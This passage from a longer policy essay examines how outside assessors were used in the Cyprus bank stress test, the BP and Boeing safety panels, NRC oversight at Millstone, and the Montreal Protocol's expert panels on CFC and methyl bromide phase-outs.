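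In the adverse scenario, the institutions would have €13 billion of capital, provisions and earnings to absorb €18.5 billion of losses. They would also need €3 billion to meet a 6% requirement, leaving a shortfall of €8.5 billion for the group. PIMCO reported €8.9 billion because some institutions had a surplus, which generally could not be used to cover a shortfall at another. In the milder base scenario, with a 9% requirement, the shortfall was €6 billion.

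The banks disputed the estimate. Hellenic Bank accused PIMCO of gross errors, as Financial Mirror's *CYPRUS* reported. After the Bank of Cyprus also complained, the central bank paid BlackRock €545,000 to review PIMCO's work. BlackRock's analysis suggested a capital need about €1 billion lower than PIMCO's estimate. Psyllides's *Former CBC boss withheld recapitalisation report from new government* recounts the allegation that the central bank's governor, Panicos Demetriades, kept this from the new government. Demetriades replied that BlackRock's report arrived after the rescue was agreed and was never meant to replace PIMCO's findings. Christou's sources said that the central bank had received a preliminary version almost two months before the agreement.

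BlackRock was a losing bidder and worked from a redacted draft, so its lower figure isn't obviously the better one. The difference between the two firms' estimates was also smaller than the effect of the steering committee's choice of capital requirement. If the committee had required 9% in the adverse scenario instead of 6%, the three large domestic banks alone would have needed another €1.2 billion (3% of their €39.9 billion of risk-weighted assets).

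The figure came under political pressure from both sides. According to Cyprus Mail's *Our View*, members of parliament had expected a need of no more than €6 billion and urged the central bank to push for a lower amount because the country could not otherwise carry the debt. Demetriades reportedly told the president that the creditors wanted the highest figure possible.

The master's thesis *PIMCO stress test on Cyprus Banking System* (Solomonides, 2017) concludes that PIMCO overestimated how much capital the banks needed, which made the programme much bigger than necessary. Demetriades has argued in PIMCO's defence that events turned out worse than the adverse scenario. The unemployment figures support him. PIMCO's adverse scenario had unemployment peaking at 14.6% in 2014, but by the time the rescue was agreed in spring 2013, the European Commission was forecasting 16.9% for 2014 (programme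 document, on the website of the ESM, the euro area's rescue fund).

The Commission expected the rescue to deepen the recession, partly because depositors would lose money and spend less. If PIMCO's estimate increased those losses, it also helped deepen the recession, making PIMCO's own scenario look mild by comparison. Heavy loan losses after March 2013 would therefore not show that PIMCO had judged the loans correctly in 2012.

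### Did an outsider's name restore confidence?

The case for hiring an outsider is that it has no past decisions in the country to defend and has a reputation elsewhere to protect. Ireland's central bank said it wanted an estimate that would be "fully credible to the international markets".

A well-known firm's name provides only limited assurance that a stress test is reliable. PIMCO's report relied on information from the banks and the central bank that PIMCO had not independently verified. It used assumptions agreed with the steering committee, and its disclaimer states that "No representation is made that the assumptions are reasonable". Oliver Wyman's *Asset Quality Review and Bottom-Up Stress Test Exercise* (2012) also opens with qualifications and limiting conditions. Investors who relied on either firm's results also had to trust the officials responsible for the scenario.

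In Ireland and Spain, the estimate also came with public money large enough to cover it.

| | Ireland | Spain | Cyprus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm | BlackRock Solutions | Oliver Wyman | PIMCO |
| Results published | March 2011 | September 2012 | Spring 2013 |
| Capital need in the severe scenario | €24 billion, including buffers | €59.3 billion, or €53.7 billion after mergers and tax | €8.9 billion |
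| Rescue money | €35 billion for banks | Up to €100 billion for banks | Up to €10 billion for banks and government together |

Irish and Spanish investors learned roughly how large the banks' capital shortfall was and that someone had promised to cover it. Either fact could have reassured them, so a later recovery in confidence would not show that the firm's name had caused it.

In Cyprus, the outside firm, PIMCO, was just as prominent, but its name did not make up for the shortage of public money. The economist Michaelides (2014), who later sat on the central bank's board, puts the whole package at about €17 billion, and Cyprus had to find around €7 billion of that by making the banks' own creditors and depositors pay. The two largest banks received no rescue money for their capital needs. At the Bank of Cyprus, the authorities converted 37.5% of every deposit above the insured limit into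 shares and froze another 22.5%. The banks stayed closed until 28 March, and the government then restricted withdrawals and transfers.

Cyprus isn't a clean test either. The first version of the deal, on 16 March, would have taken money from insured depositors as well, and parliament rejected it. The proposal would probably have frightened depositors whatever PIMCO had found.

Spain comes closest to separating the two effects, because the promise of money preceded the first estimate by 12 days and the second by more than three months. But in July 2012, the president of the European Central Bank, Mario Draghi, promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, so any calm that followed the September test is hard to attribute to the test. In June, Euromoney had doubted that the first results would do much to reduce the market's anxiety, and quoted one view that they were merely a variation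 on an official audit process from February.

The evidence that an outside firm's name alone helps is therefore thin. The case that outside firms improved the estimates is stronger, since PIMCO showed that provisions were too low even though they looked adequate under the official definition. But a more believable estimate of a large loss gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money unless they also know who will cover the loss. In Cyprus, word leaked in December 2012 that the banks might need as much as €10 billion, but depositors did not learn until the following March that they would have to pay.

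## Whether a firm is operating safely

A safety panel judges which hazards a firm faces, whether the controls against them work, and whether managers find and repair the controls that don't. A stress test produces a figure for the capital a bank needs, even if people dispute it, but a safety panel has no comparable result because nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a particular refinery will explode next year.

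The hazard behind the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery was a tower containing flammable liquid. The controls included a level gauge, an alarm and a drum to catch any overflow. According to Baker and colleagues' summary of the CSB's early findings, staff started the unit although the gauge, the alarm and a valve were faulty, and the drum vented into the open air instead of feeding a flare. Managers had also allowed occupied trailers as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the release, and everyone who died was in or near them.

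An accident investigator asks why a particular release happened and why it killed so many people, while a panel asks whether managers who tolerated a faulty alarm in one unit also tolerate faulty equipment elsewhere. The Baker panel reviewed all five of BP's US refineries, and under its charter it was not to assign blame or repeat the CSB's search for root causes. In practice, the two kinds of inquiry overlap. The CSB traced the explosion to failings at every level of the company and called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in preventing such accidents.

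### Why injury rates are a poor guide to disasters

Companies often measure safety by counting injuries. In the US, the standard calculation is:

injury rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The injury rate here is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 employees work in a year. A refinery whose 2,000 workers put in 4 million hours and suffer 20 injuries in a year has a rate of 1. If it halves its injuries by issuing better gloves and training its drivers, the rate falls to 0.5, but the chance of an explosion stays the same.

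Engineers call the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases process safety. It depends on factors such as corrosion, pressure relief and alarm design, which workers can't control by being careful. Baker and colleagues found that BP mistook a substantial fall in its injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of a major accident.

Texas City had better evidence available than its injury rate. Between 1995 and the explosion, the same drum had four other serious releases, each of which produced a cloud of flammable vapour at ground level that did not ignite. A cloud that disperses may injure nobody and so leave the injury rate unchanged, but it is a much more important warning than a sprained ankle.

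Counting major accidents doesn't solve the problem because they are too rare. Suppose one refinery has a 1% chance of a major accident each year and another has a 5% chance. Their chances of going ten years without one are:

- safer refinery: 0.99¹⁰ = 90%
- more dangerous refinery: 0.95¹⁰ = 60%

Both will probably go a decade without an accident, even though one is five times as dangerous as the other. For the same reason, it is hard to judge a panel by whether accidents happen after it reports.

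The Baker panel therefore recommended that BP also track leading indicators, which are measurements that might reveal a problem before an accident. One example is the share of equipment overdue for inspection. These indicators are imperfect too, since a pipe can fail the day after it passes an inspection.

### BP's refineries

James Baker, the panel's chairman, was a lawyer and former US secretary of state. The other ten members included an admiral who had run the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, an MIT professor of system safety, a psychologist who had worked on air accidents, a former CSB board member, and retired executives from DuPont and ConocoPhillips. The labour representative monitored refinery safety for the main refinery workers' union. He had worked at a chemical plant in Texas City owned by Amoco, which also owned the refinery before BP did.

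In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, the CSB's chair thanked BP for funding the panel and praised its independence. Her agency had proposed the panel, so her praise isn't a detached assessment.

The panel could not compel BP to cooperate, but it received more than 340,000 pages of documents and its staff interviewed over 700 people. BP withheld legally privileged papers, personnel files, some emails and a few documents it considered sensitive. The panel's staff received oral briefings on the substance of some of these. Nobody searched the company's email systematically. The panel believed BP had acted in good faith, but it could not check the company's claims of legal privilege.

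Baker and colleagues found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, including tolerance of major departures from safe practice. BP's auditors focused more on whether legally required management systems existed than on whether they worked. Successive audits found the same faults, especially overdue equipment inspections. Each level of the company combined safety figures before passing them up, so reports to the head of refining and marketing no longer showed refineries separately, and a reassuring average could hide trouble at one of them.

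The panel couldn't determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs. This was probably the question with the most serious legal consequences for BP, and the panel had neither sworn testimony nor a full search of the emails.

The panel made ten recommendations. It asked BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually on the company's progress. It also asked the board to publish its own reports.

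### Boeing's delegated work

Over 1,000 Boeing employees do the delegated certification work that the Boeing panel reviewed. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts while on Boeing's payroll. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, does not state who paid for the panel's work, but the FAA provided data analysts.

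The panel's members judged Boeing against the safety manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, and against their own experience. They also used the psychologist James Reason's model of safety culture, in which employees report problems, managers treat them fairly when they do, and the organisation learns from the reports and adapts. Boeing had adopted the same model, so the panel was partly judging the company by its own standards.

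Boeing's written procedures met the international standard, but many employees couldn't explain them, and the company kept changing them. One revision of the main safety manual came with no explanation beyond "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many people completed its safety training but didn't measure whether they had become competent.

The most troubling findings were about what happened when employees raised problems. Employees doubted that Boeing's internal reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that managers recorded these concerns or resolved them systematically. A manager who controlled an employee's pay could also be the one investigating that employee's complaint. Boeing had reorganised the delegated certifiers to protect them from pressure, and the panel thought this had helped. But managers could still retaliate through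 salaries and the rankings used to decide furloughs.

The members also examined what Boeing rewarded. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus awarded to executives for 2022. In August 2023, while the panel was at work, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The bonus matters more than the wording, since a company can easily adopt either sentence.

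### Millstone's reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used outside assessors differently at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. The operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, shut down the first reactor for refuelling in November 1995, around the time NRC staff identified potential violations there, according to the NRC (1997). By August 1996, all three were shut down.

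The NRC already had plenty of diagnoses of the company's problems. Its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) lists company studies going back to 1991, which found that managers failed to fix problems and tended to punish employees who reported them. In January 1996 the company found that many of these faults remained because it had not carried out the earlier recommendations effectively. Employees and others were bringing an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, a sign that they didn't trust the company to deal with them. The NRC had also cited the company for violations, but this hadn't corrected the problems.

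The NRC therefore issued two orders. The first, in August 1996, required the company to hire independent engineers, whose qualifications and independence the NRC had to approve (NRC, 1996). The company was already checking whether each reactor matched the design in its licence. The engineers examined selected systems to see whether the company had found and corrected the discrepancies.

The second order, in October, dealt with the treatment of employees. The company had 30 days to propose an outside organisation and 60 days to produce a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation. The outside organisation then had to:

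- observe how the company carried out its plan
- audit the company's handling of concerns and investigate alleged harassment where necessary
- report at least every three months to the company and the NRC at the same time

The last requirement meant that the company couldn't negotiate over a draft before the NRC saw it. The assessors also had unrestricted access to the site once they passed the NRC's security checks. If an employee brought them a safety concern but refused to take it to the company or the NRC, the assessors had to forward it to the NRC themselves. They could hide the employee's name from the company but not from the NRC, which might have discouraged some employees from talking.

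The engineering firms Sargent & Lundy and Parsons Power did the technical checks, and Little Harbor Consultants oversaw the treatment of employees. Like the firms that tested banks in the euro crisis, they were contractors, so Millstone is only a partial precedent. The company paid them, and experiments with pollution auditors showed that payment by the assessed firm can bias the results. The NRC's independence rule was also fairly narrow. It excluded anyone directly involved in the Millstone activities under review, but did not explicitly exclude a consultant who had worked for the same company elsewhere.

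### What surveys, interviews and documents can miss

The BP and Boeing panels both combined documents, interviews and surveys, because each can reveal things the others miss. Documents show what a company has told its employees to do. Interviews show what some of them actually do, and surveys show how widespread an attitude is.

The Baker panel wrote its own survey because it found no suitable existing one. Workers at all five refineries could respond anonymously to 65 statements, such as "This refinery provides adequate training on hazard identification, control and reporting." Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72%) responded. This rate is high for a voluntary survey, but it leaves considerable uncertainty. If 20% of respondents gave a negative answer, the share of the whole workforce with a negative view could be anywhere from 14% to 42%, depending on what the nonrespondents thought.

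The panel also had to decide how much dissatisfaction was too much. It told BP's managers to pay attention to a question when negative answers approached 20%, and particular attention when they exceeded 25%. The panel relied on its own judgement to set these thresholds because no other company had taken the survey. For the same reason, it could use the results to compare the cultures of BP's refineries with one another, but not with those of BP's competitors.

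The Boeing panel relied on seven surveys that Boeing and two labour unions had carried out. Using existing surveys was quicker than running new ones, but the company and the unions had written the questions for their own purposes. They also had an interest in the results, since the company and the unions negotiate with each other over pay and working conditions.

In interviews, the assessor can ask why somebody gave an answer. But people may be afraid to speak openly, and the group interviewed may be unrepresentative. The Baker panel's staff interviewed 360 hourly workers and contractors without company or union representatives present, and promised not to tell BP what they said. BP's lawyers attended interviews with senior refinery managers and with any other manager who asked for a lawyer. The panel thought the managers were generally candid, although they had reason to be careful.

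The selection of interviewees is a subtler problem. At four refineries, the panel's staff chose which of BP's hourly workers to interview from lists that the company and the union had compiled together. At the fifth, Cherry Point, the workers had no union and BP compiled the list alone. The panel found the most open and trusting environment at Cherry Point. That finding may well be correct, especially as 74% of the workforce answered the survey, but the interviews support it less strongly than they would if someone else had compiled the list.

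A document review can cover years of activity, and nobody can adjust an old record to suit an interviewer's question. The main weakness of such a review is that a company can have excellent procedures that nobody follows. The Boeing panel found that Boeing's procedures still described an organisational structure that the company had already replaced, and only interviews could establish which structure people were using.

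The Baker panel also sent in engineers, and an episode at the Whiting refinery in Indiana illustrates why this was useful. A rupture disk is a thin barrier that bursts when the pressure in a vessel becomes dangerous. At Whiting, the disks sat below relief valves. A disk responds to the difference in pressure between its two sides, so gas trapped between the disk and the valve stops it from bursting when it should:

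pressure at which the disk bursts = rated pressure + trapped pressure

In March 2006, the panel's engineers found trapped pressure above several disks on one tower. A disk rated to burst at 100 units of pressure would burst only at 130 if 30 units were trapped above it. Operators had recorded too much pressure at seven of the eight disks in every quarterly log for the previous two years. BP corrected the fault quickly once the engineers pointed it out.

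The evidence had been in BP's files all along, but it took someone who understood the equipment to recognise what it meant. Nobody had acted on the readings, and a survey would probably have missed this problem too, because the operators were doing their job by writing them down.

Even the engineers saw only a sample. Teams of five or six spent two weeks at each of four refineries and moved on from an area once they had found enough to judge it. At Texas City, the panel agreed to rely mainly on an audit that BP had commissioned under a legal settlement with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and sent its own consultants to observe.

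### What each firm had to do next

| | BP | Boeing | Millstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the assessment | BP, at the CSB's urging | Congress | NRC |
| Assessors | 11-member panel with staff and consultants | 24-member panel, including FAA staff | Contractors that the NRC approved |
| Main question | Does BP manage major hazards well at its US refineries? | Can Boeing be trusted with delegated safety work? | Has the company fixed its reactors and its treatment of employees? |
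| What the firm had to do | Nothing, although it had promised to act | Give the FAA a plan that took account of the findings | Answer every recommendation and satisfy the NRC |
| Consequence of doing too little | Public criticism | Action under the FAA's existing powers | Reactors stay shut |

BP accepted the panel's advice voluntarily. In 2007, it appointed panel member L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive, as the independent monitor. He knew the recommendations well, but he was also checking whether advice he had helped write was working. He reported to BP's board, which could decide for itself whether progress was adequate.

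Two days after the panel's report became public in February 2024, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for correcting its quality problems, and told it to include the panel's findings. Boeing delivered the plan in May. That September, the FAA said that both it and Boeing were addressing the recommendations comprehensively. An action plan does not show that employees have become more willing to report problems.

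The FAA's later decisions give mixed evidence about Boeing's safety. In 2025, it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years and let the company resume issuing some of the certificates that declare individual new aircraft safe to fly. It also proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a delegated certifier to approve a 737 Max that the certifier thought didn't meet the standards. The violations occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, while the panel was still working. They support its warning about pressure on certifiers, but they can't show whether its recommendations later reduced that pressure.

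At Millstone, the company could not restart a reactor until it had shown the NRC that its programmes were effective. NRC staff made both orders part of each reactor's restart plan (NRC, 1999). They relied on more than the contractors, and their paper on the third reactor's readiness (NRC, 1998) also covers the company's system for correcting faults and a separate NRC safety inspection.

The third reactor restarted in the summer of 1998 and the second in the spring of 1999. The owner closed the first permanently. Outside oversight of how the company treated its employees was to continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC. The NRC had expected to review whether the oversight was still needed 12 to 24 months after the company started carrying out its plan.

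### Did BP's panel change anything?

Critics of safety panels argue that they describe a bad culture without changing it. BP's later record partly supports them. In October 2009, OSHA proposed a fine of $87.4 million over Texas City, then the largest in the agency's history. Most of it was for hazards that BP had allegedly failed to correct under the settlement it signed after the explosion. In August 2010, BP agreed to pay $50.6 million of the fine.

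This happened less than three years after the panel reported, at a refinery it had examined. The fine concerned legal duties under the settlement, however, and the panel had deliberately not assessed whether BP was complying with the law. BP could have improved its leadership and training, as the panel asked, while falling behind on the repairs it had promised OSHA. But a company following the panel's advice to track known faults until it fixed them should have had fewer overdue repairs.

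The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 workers in April 2010, is better known but harder to interpret. BP was in charge of the well, while Transocean owned and ran the rig. The panel's mandate covered only the US refineries, so its members never examined offshore drilling, and it would be unfair to blame them for missing hazards there.

Still, the panel had addressed its first recommendation to the board and chief executive of the whole BP group, who were also responsible for drilling. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused lost working time. As at Texas City, the injury record gave little warning of a major accident. The lesson about injury rates applied to drilling as much as to refining, but there is little sign that people on the rig had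 learned it.

In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery in Ohio, another of the five that the panel had reviewed. The link with the panel's work is weak, because 15 years had passed since its report and BP had changed its chief executive several times. The panel had warned that the company's commitment might fade with time and changes of management. After accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP had already failed to apply the lessons across its US refineries.

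This evidence doesn't show how many accidents BP would have had without the panel. The engineers removed one hazard when they found the trapped pressure at Whiting. But the evidence suggests that a respected panel and a voluntary promise are not enough to make a large company fix its known faults.

Millstone is the best evidence that outside assessment can do more. Years of studies had changed little there, and the company made enough progress to restart two reactors only after the NRC made that progress a condition of restarting. But the assessors can't be given all the credit, because the company was losing money while the reactors were shut and had brought in new managers, and either might have led to improvements without them. The assessors did give the NRC a way to check the company's claims before it allowed a restart and gave up its strongest source of pressure.

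Few regulators could copy this. The NRC was dealing with reactors that were already shut, whereas closing Boeing's factories would have hurt airlines and thousands of suppliers. The FAA's nearest equivalent was the monthly limit of 38 aircraft it placed on 737 Max production after a door plug blew out in January 2024. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 based on its own inspections of Boeing's production lines, without requiring the company to complete the panel's 53 recommendations first.

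## How experts write a technical schedule

Boeing wrote its own action plan after its expert panel reported. A government that wants a whole industry to stop using a dangerous product can't let each firm choose its own deadline. But officials seldom know how quickly firms could manage without the product.

Governments faced this problem under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. These chemicals include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting.

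### The parts of a schedule

A technical schedule has six main parts. The table shows how they applied to methyl bromide in industrialised countries.

| Part | Purpose | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fixes the amount from which cuts are measured | Consumption in 1991 |
| Dated steps | Say how much users must cut, and by when | 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001, 70% in 2003, 100% in 2005 |
| Feasibility evidence | Shows whether users can meet each step | Specialists' reports on substitutes |
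| Exemptions | Allow for uses that can't stop in time | "Critical uses" from 2005 |
| Review dates | Make somebody look at the schedule again | At least every four years |
| Triggers | Change the pace when a stated condition is met | None that worked automatically |

Even a neutral-looking baseline affects which firms bear the greatest burden. Suppose one firm used 1,000 tonnes in the base year, while a similar firm had already cut its use from 1,000 tonnes to 600. A 50% cut leaves the first firm with 500 tonnes and the second, which acted early, with only 300.

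A review requires people to meet, though they may then change nothing, while a trigger takes effect without a new decision. For example, the Dawes plan's prosperity index would have raised Germany's payments automatically. Anyone writing a schedule for the pace of AI development would also have to choose between a review and a trigger.

### When substitutes fall short

Suppose an industry uses 1,000 tonnes of a harmful chemical a year, and a rule requires a 50% cut by year five. A panel finds that substitutes will be ready for only 40% of use by then, and for another 5% in each of the next two years. The industry will therefore exceed the 500-tonne limit by 100 tonnes in year five and by 50 tonnes in year six, and will meet it in year seven.

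The government could move the date to year seven. If it sets temporary limits of 600 and 550 tonnes, the industry uses 150 tonnes more than the original rule allowed, which does more harm to the people the chemical affects. Without temporary limits, users could put off switching and keep using 1,000 tonnes in both years, which would raise the excess to 1,000 tonnes.

It could instead keep the date and exempt the uses that have no substitute. The excess is again 150 tonnes if the exemptions shrink as substitutes arrive. The pollution still harms the public, but the exemptions also put the firms that paid to switch at a disadvantage, because they now compete with exempt firms that didn't. Every firm also gains a reason to argue that the substitutes don't work for it.

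The last option is to hold everybody to 500 tonnes to force the development of substitutes. Users without a substitute must then cut production, close or pay for a hurried search for one. If each tonne they give up costs them €50,000 in profit, they lose €7.5 million over the two years, and their workers and customers may share the loss. The loss could be smaller, since firms sometimes find a substitute sooner than expected when they need one to stay in business.

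A panel can estimate both figures, but it has no technical method for deciding whether preventing 150 tonnes is worth €7.5 million. A 50% cut is feasible at a price, so a panel that reports only that it is "not feasible" has decided, without saying so, that the cut is not worth the money.

### The ozone panel

Before the treaty existed, experts had tried to judge how far CFC use could fall. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002), environmental policy scholar Edward Parson describes two American studies from 1979. The Rand Corporation concluded that the US could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50%. Both studies drew on surveys and interviews with industry, and supporters of deeper cuts didn't know enough about the technology to contradict the findings.

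The 1987 treaty required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by 1998 and set up expert panels to advise on later changes. The technology panel started work in late 1988 and became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) after 1990. Its organisers divided the work by use, with separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. Most members came from companies that used the chemicals. The organisers at first excluded experts from the CFC producers, which had a long record of obstruction, but admitted them in 1990 after the first assessment.

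According to Parson, the panel often reported that users could make faster and deeper cuts than people had believed, and these judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Measurements showing that the ozone layer was getting worse also contributed to the new dates, but the panel gave governments grounds to believe that industry could meet them. Within 15 years of the treaty, the world had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%.

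The panel keeps its advice formally separate from governments' decisions. Under the United Nations Environment Programme's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, it neither recommends policy nor judges the merits of a country's plans. Governments nominate its 18 to 22 members and appoint them for up to four years at a time. Members serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from governments, employers or campaign groups. They work by consensus, but their reports must reflect minority views. Outsiders may submit evidence but can't attend as observers.

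Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but they can still have an employer, and they have to keep working there even if they tell the panel something the employer doesn't want to hear. Stephen Andersen, the panel's founding co-chair, was also a senior manager at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at the time, according to the biographical note published by Andersen and Sherman. In a disclosure posted by UNEP, another member declares a full-time EPA job supporting the US move away from ozone-depleting chemicals. The terms of reference exclude anyone who currently represents a government under the treaty, but not other government employees.

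### Parson's explanation

Companies normally have little reason to lend their best engineers to a body that might recommend restrictions on them. Parson argues that they did so for the ozone panel because governments had already agreed on the 50% cut and were threatening to go further. Firms that depended on CFCs needed substitutes quickly, and the panel's working groups let them solve problems with competitors' specialists, with protection from competition law. Even the largest firms couldn't have assembled that much expertise alone. Members also learned which markets were about to change and gained the respect of other leading engineers.

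The meetings that produced advice for governments also produced and spread new ways to avoid CFCs, so the panel was changing what was feasible while measuring it. This helps explain why its estimates tended to be cautious, and is a reason to be wary of any finding about feasibility that experts make before a rule exists.

Parson identifies three conditions for success:

- The problem must be hard enough to need several organisations, but narrow enough for a technical group to solve.
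- Members must know enough about one another's work to spot a weak claim, and have different enough interests to want to expose it.
- Members must gain something from taking part, but not so much that they spend their time manoeuvring against competitors.

A maker of one substitute would challenge exaggerated claims about another. All the makers wanted a fast transition, but the companies that would have to buy the substitutes had reason to resist one that was too fast.

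Parson supports his explanation by comparing the panel's successes with its failures. Where members believed they could block further controls, the panel attracted less serious participation and wrote weaker reports. This comparison is better evidence for his explanation than the CFC success alone, which may have had other causes. For instance, a few large chemical companies made most CFCs and could expect to profit from selling the replacements.

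### Exemptions for methyl bromide

The makers of methyl bromide had no replacement to sell, and many farmers who used it hoped to keep it. The treaty made this possible by letting governments request exemptions for "critical" uses in 2005 and later years. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the government had to determine that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The treaty's test for CFC exemptions was stricter, because the use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.

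TEAP has a subsidiary committee of methyl bromide specialists that reviews the requests. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) sets out the procedure at the time:

- Governments submitted their requests by 31 January.
- The committee checked them against the treaty's criteria and asked for missing information.
- TEAP reviewed the committee's work and reported that it recommended a request, was unable to recommend it, or was unable to assess it.
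- A working group of governments discussed the report, and the committee revised its findings in the light of any new information.
- The governments made the final decision at their annual meeting.

The first round covered exemptions for 2005. Governments asked for 15,838 tonnes, and the specialists recommended 13,158 tonnes, or 83%, according to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004).

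That high approval rate is weak evidence that farmers had no alternatives. The committee had originally classed 47 requests, for 10,514 tonnes, as "noted", meaning that it couldn't work out why an alternative wouldn't do but had accepted the requesting government's statement that it wouldn't. When the governments told it to decide, it recommended all or part of 44 of these requests, for a total of 8,511 tonnes. It had also approved a substantial number of requests because national or local regulations prohibited the alternatives. Farmers couldn't legally use those alternatives, even if they killed the pests, but the public authorities that prohibited them could presumably have changed the rules.

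Some of the committee's technical assumptions also had a large effect on the size of exemptions. One delegate pointed out that its standard rate for applying the gas had risen from 300 kilograms per hectare to between 350 and 450. For 1,000 hectares, the exemption would be 300 tonnes at the old rate and 450 tonnes at the top of the new range.

The committee also had to judge what farmers could afford. In 2010 it indicated that an alternative was not financially feasible if it reduced a firm's gross margin by more than about 15 to 20%, according to *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions*. For a strawberry grower with a gross margin of $10,000 per hectare, an alternative that reduced it to $9,000 would count as feasible, but one that reduced it to $7,500 would not. Economists can estimate these margins, but they can't measure how much of the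 margin a grower should have to give up to protect the ozone layer. The committee made a political choice about who should pay and expressed it as a test of feasibility.

### The dispute over the committee

An exchange at the governments' meeting in Montreal in March 2004 showed how exposed the committee was to pressure. A representative of California's strawberry growers said that the recommended amount was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. Jonathan Banks, the committee's co-chair, found the argument strong and immediately agreed with the figure. The European Community's delegate objected that this was unfair to countries with no representative in the room to ask for more. UNEP records both Banks's agreement and his later explanation that he had only repeated the growers' number and hadn't meant to endorse it, and that the committee couldn't change a recommendation in the middle of a meeting.

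Banks had a reasonable point that growers can't switch over in a single season even when alternatives exist. But his point was about the speed of the transition, and the committee had a procedure for examining such arguments with evidence. The meeting sent the request back to the committee.

Governments also disagreed about which members should stay out of a decision. The rules already excluded anyone who had helped to prepare a request or had a financial or professional interest in the outcome. UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004) lists several rival amendments. Australia proposed that members who worked for the requesting government, or received money from it, should take no part unless asked. The United States wanted to apply that restriction to members who advised their governments on negotiations and to those working for an interest that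 an exemption might harm, such as a company selling alternatives. Canada proposed a formal procedure for the governments to suspend a member.

The US proposal was partly reasonable, because a company that sells a substitute gains when the committee refuses an exemption. But it would also have restricted the members most likely to question requests, and the US was asking for more methyl bromide than anyone else. The governments had said the committee needed people with practical experience of replacing the chemical, and it would have had trouble finding them if it excluded everyone who stood to gain or lose.

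The treaty's trust fund covered travel for members from developing countries. Other members had to find their own funding, usually from the governments, organisations or companies that employed them, according to UNEP. The fund paid hardly any members for their time.

Later in 2004 the governments adopted new working procedures, including an earlier deadline for requests, according to UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*. Under the panel's present terms of reference, members of the panel and its committees must disclose their interests every year. Members who withhold information because it is commercially confidential must stay out of related discussions. If consultation doesn't settle a dispute about a panel member, three quarters of the other members can vote to exclude that person from a piece of work. UNEP says a strong opinion is not in itself a conflict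 of interest, and expects the panel to balance members with different views and affiliations, which is close to Parson's second condition.

### How the phase-out of methyl bromide turned out

The schedule allowed industrialised countries 30% of their 1991 consumption from 2003 and nothing from 2005. Pesticide Action Network's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) reports that the US received exemptions for 2005 equal to 37% of its baseline, or about 9,400 tons. The US could therefore use more in 2005 than the 2003 limit had allowed.

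Several developing countries that were ahead of their own schedule complained that the exemptions put their farmers at a disadvantage. Competitors that have already switched bear part of the cost of any exemption, and in this case many of them were in poorer countries.

Governments didn't always follow the specialists' advice. For 2008 they granted the US 5,900 of the 7,100 tons it had requested, although the committee had recommended a larger reduction, according to Beyond Pesticides' *Montreal Protocol Nations Grant U.S. Methyl Bromide Uses Despite Ban* (2006). Both accounts come from groups that campaign against pesticides, but no one disputes that US requests later fell. The request for 2009 was down to 19.5% of the baseline, according to *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The committee was still reviewing requests nearly two decades after the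 original deadline, as UNEP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024) shows.

The sociologist Brian Gareau attended the treaty's meetings from 2003 to 2006. In *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* (2008), he argues that alternatives appeared to work for strawberry growers around the world, and that the US used technical claims of infeasibility to shield its own growers from foreign competition. California's growers had given the governments a different explanation in 2004, saying that local regulations, soil types and steep slopes sometimes limited their use of the alternatives.

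*Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) compared the growers' forecasts with what happened in California as exemptions shrank, and found that events had contradicted them. But the growers had several extra years to adapt, so this doesn't show that a complete stop in 2005 would have been harmless. Substitutes can also become unavailable. California approved one, iodomethane, in 2010, but it was off the US market by 2012. A schedule that relied on iodomethane would have needed a trigger for its loss.

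### Choosing the lines for Conrail

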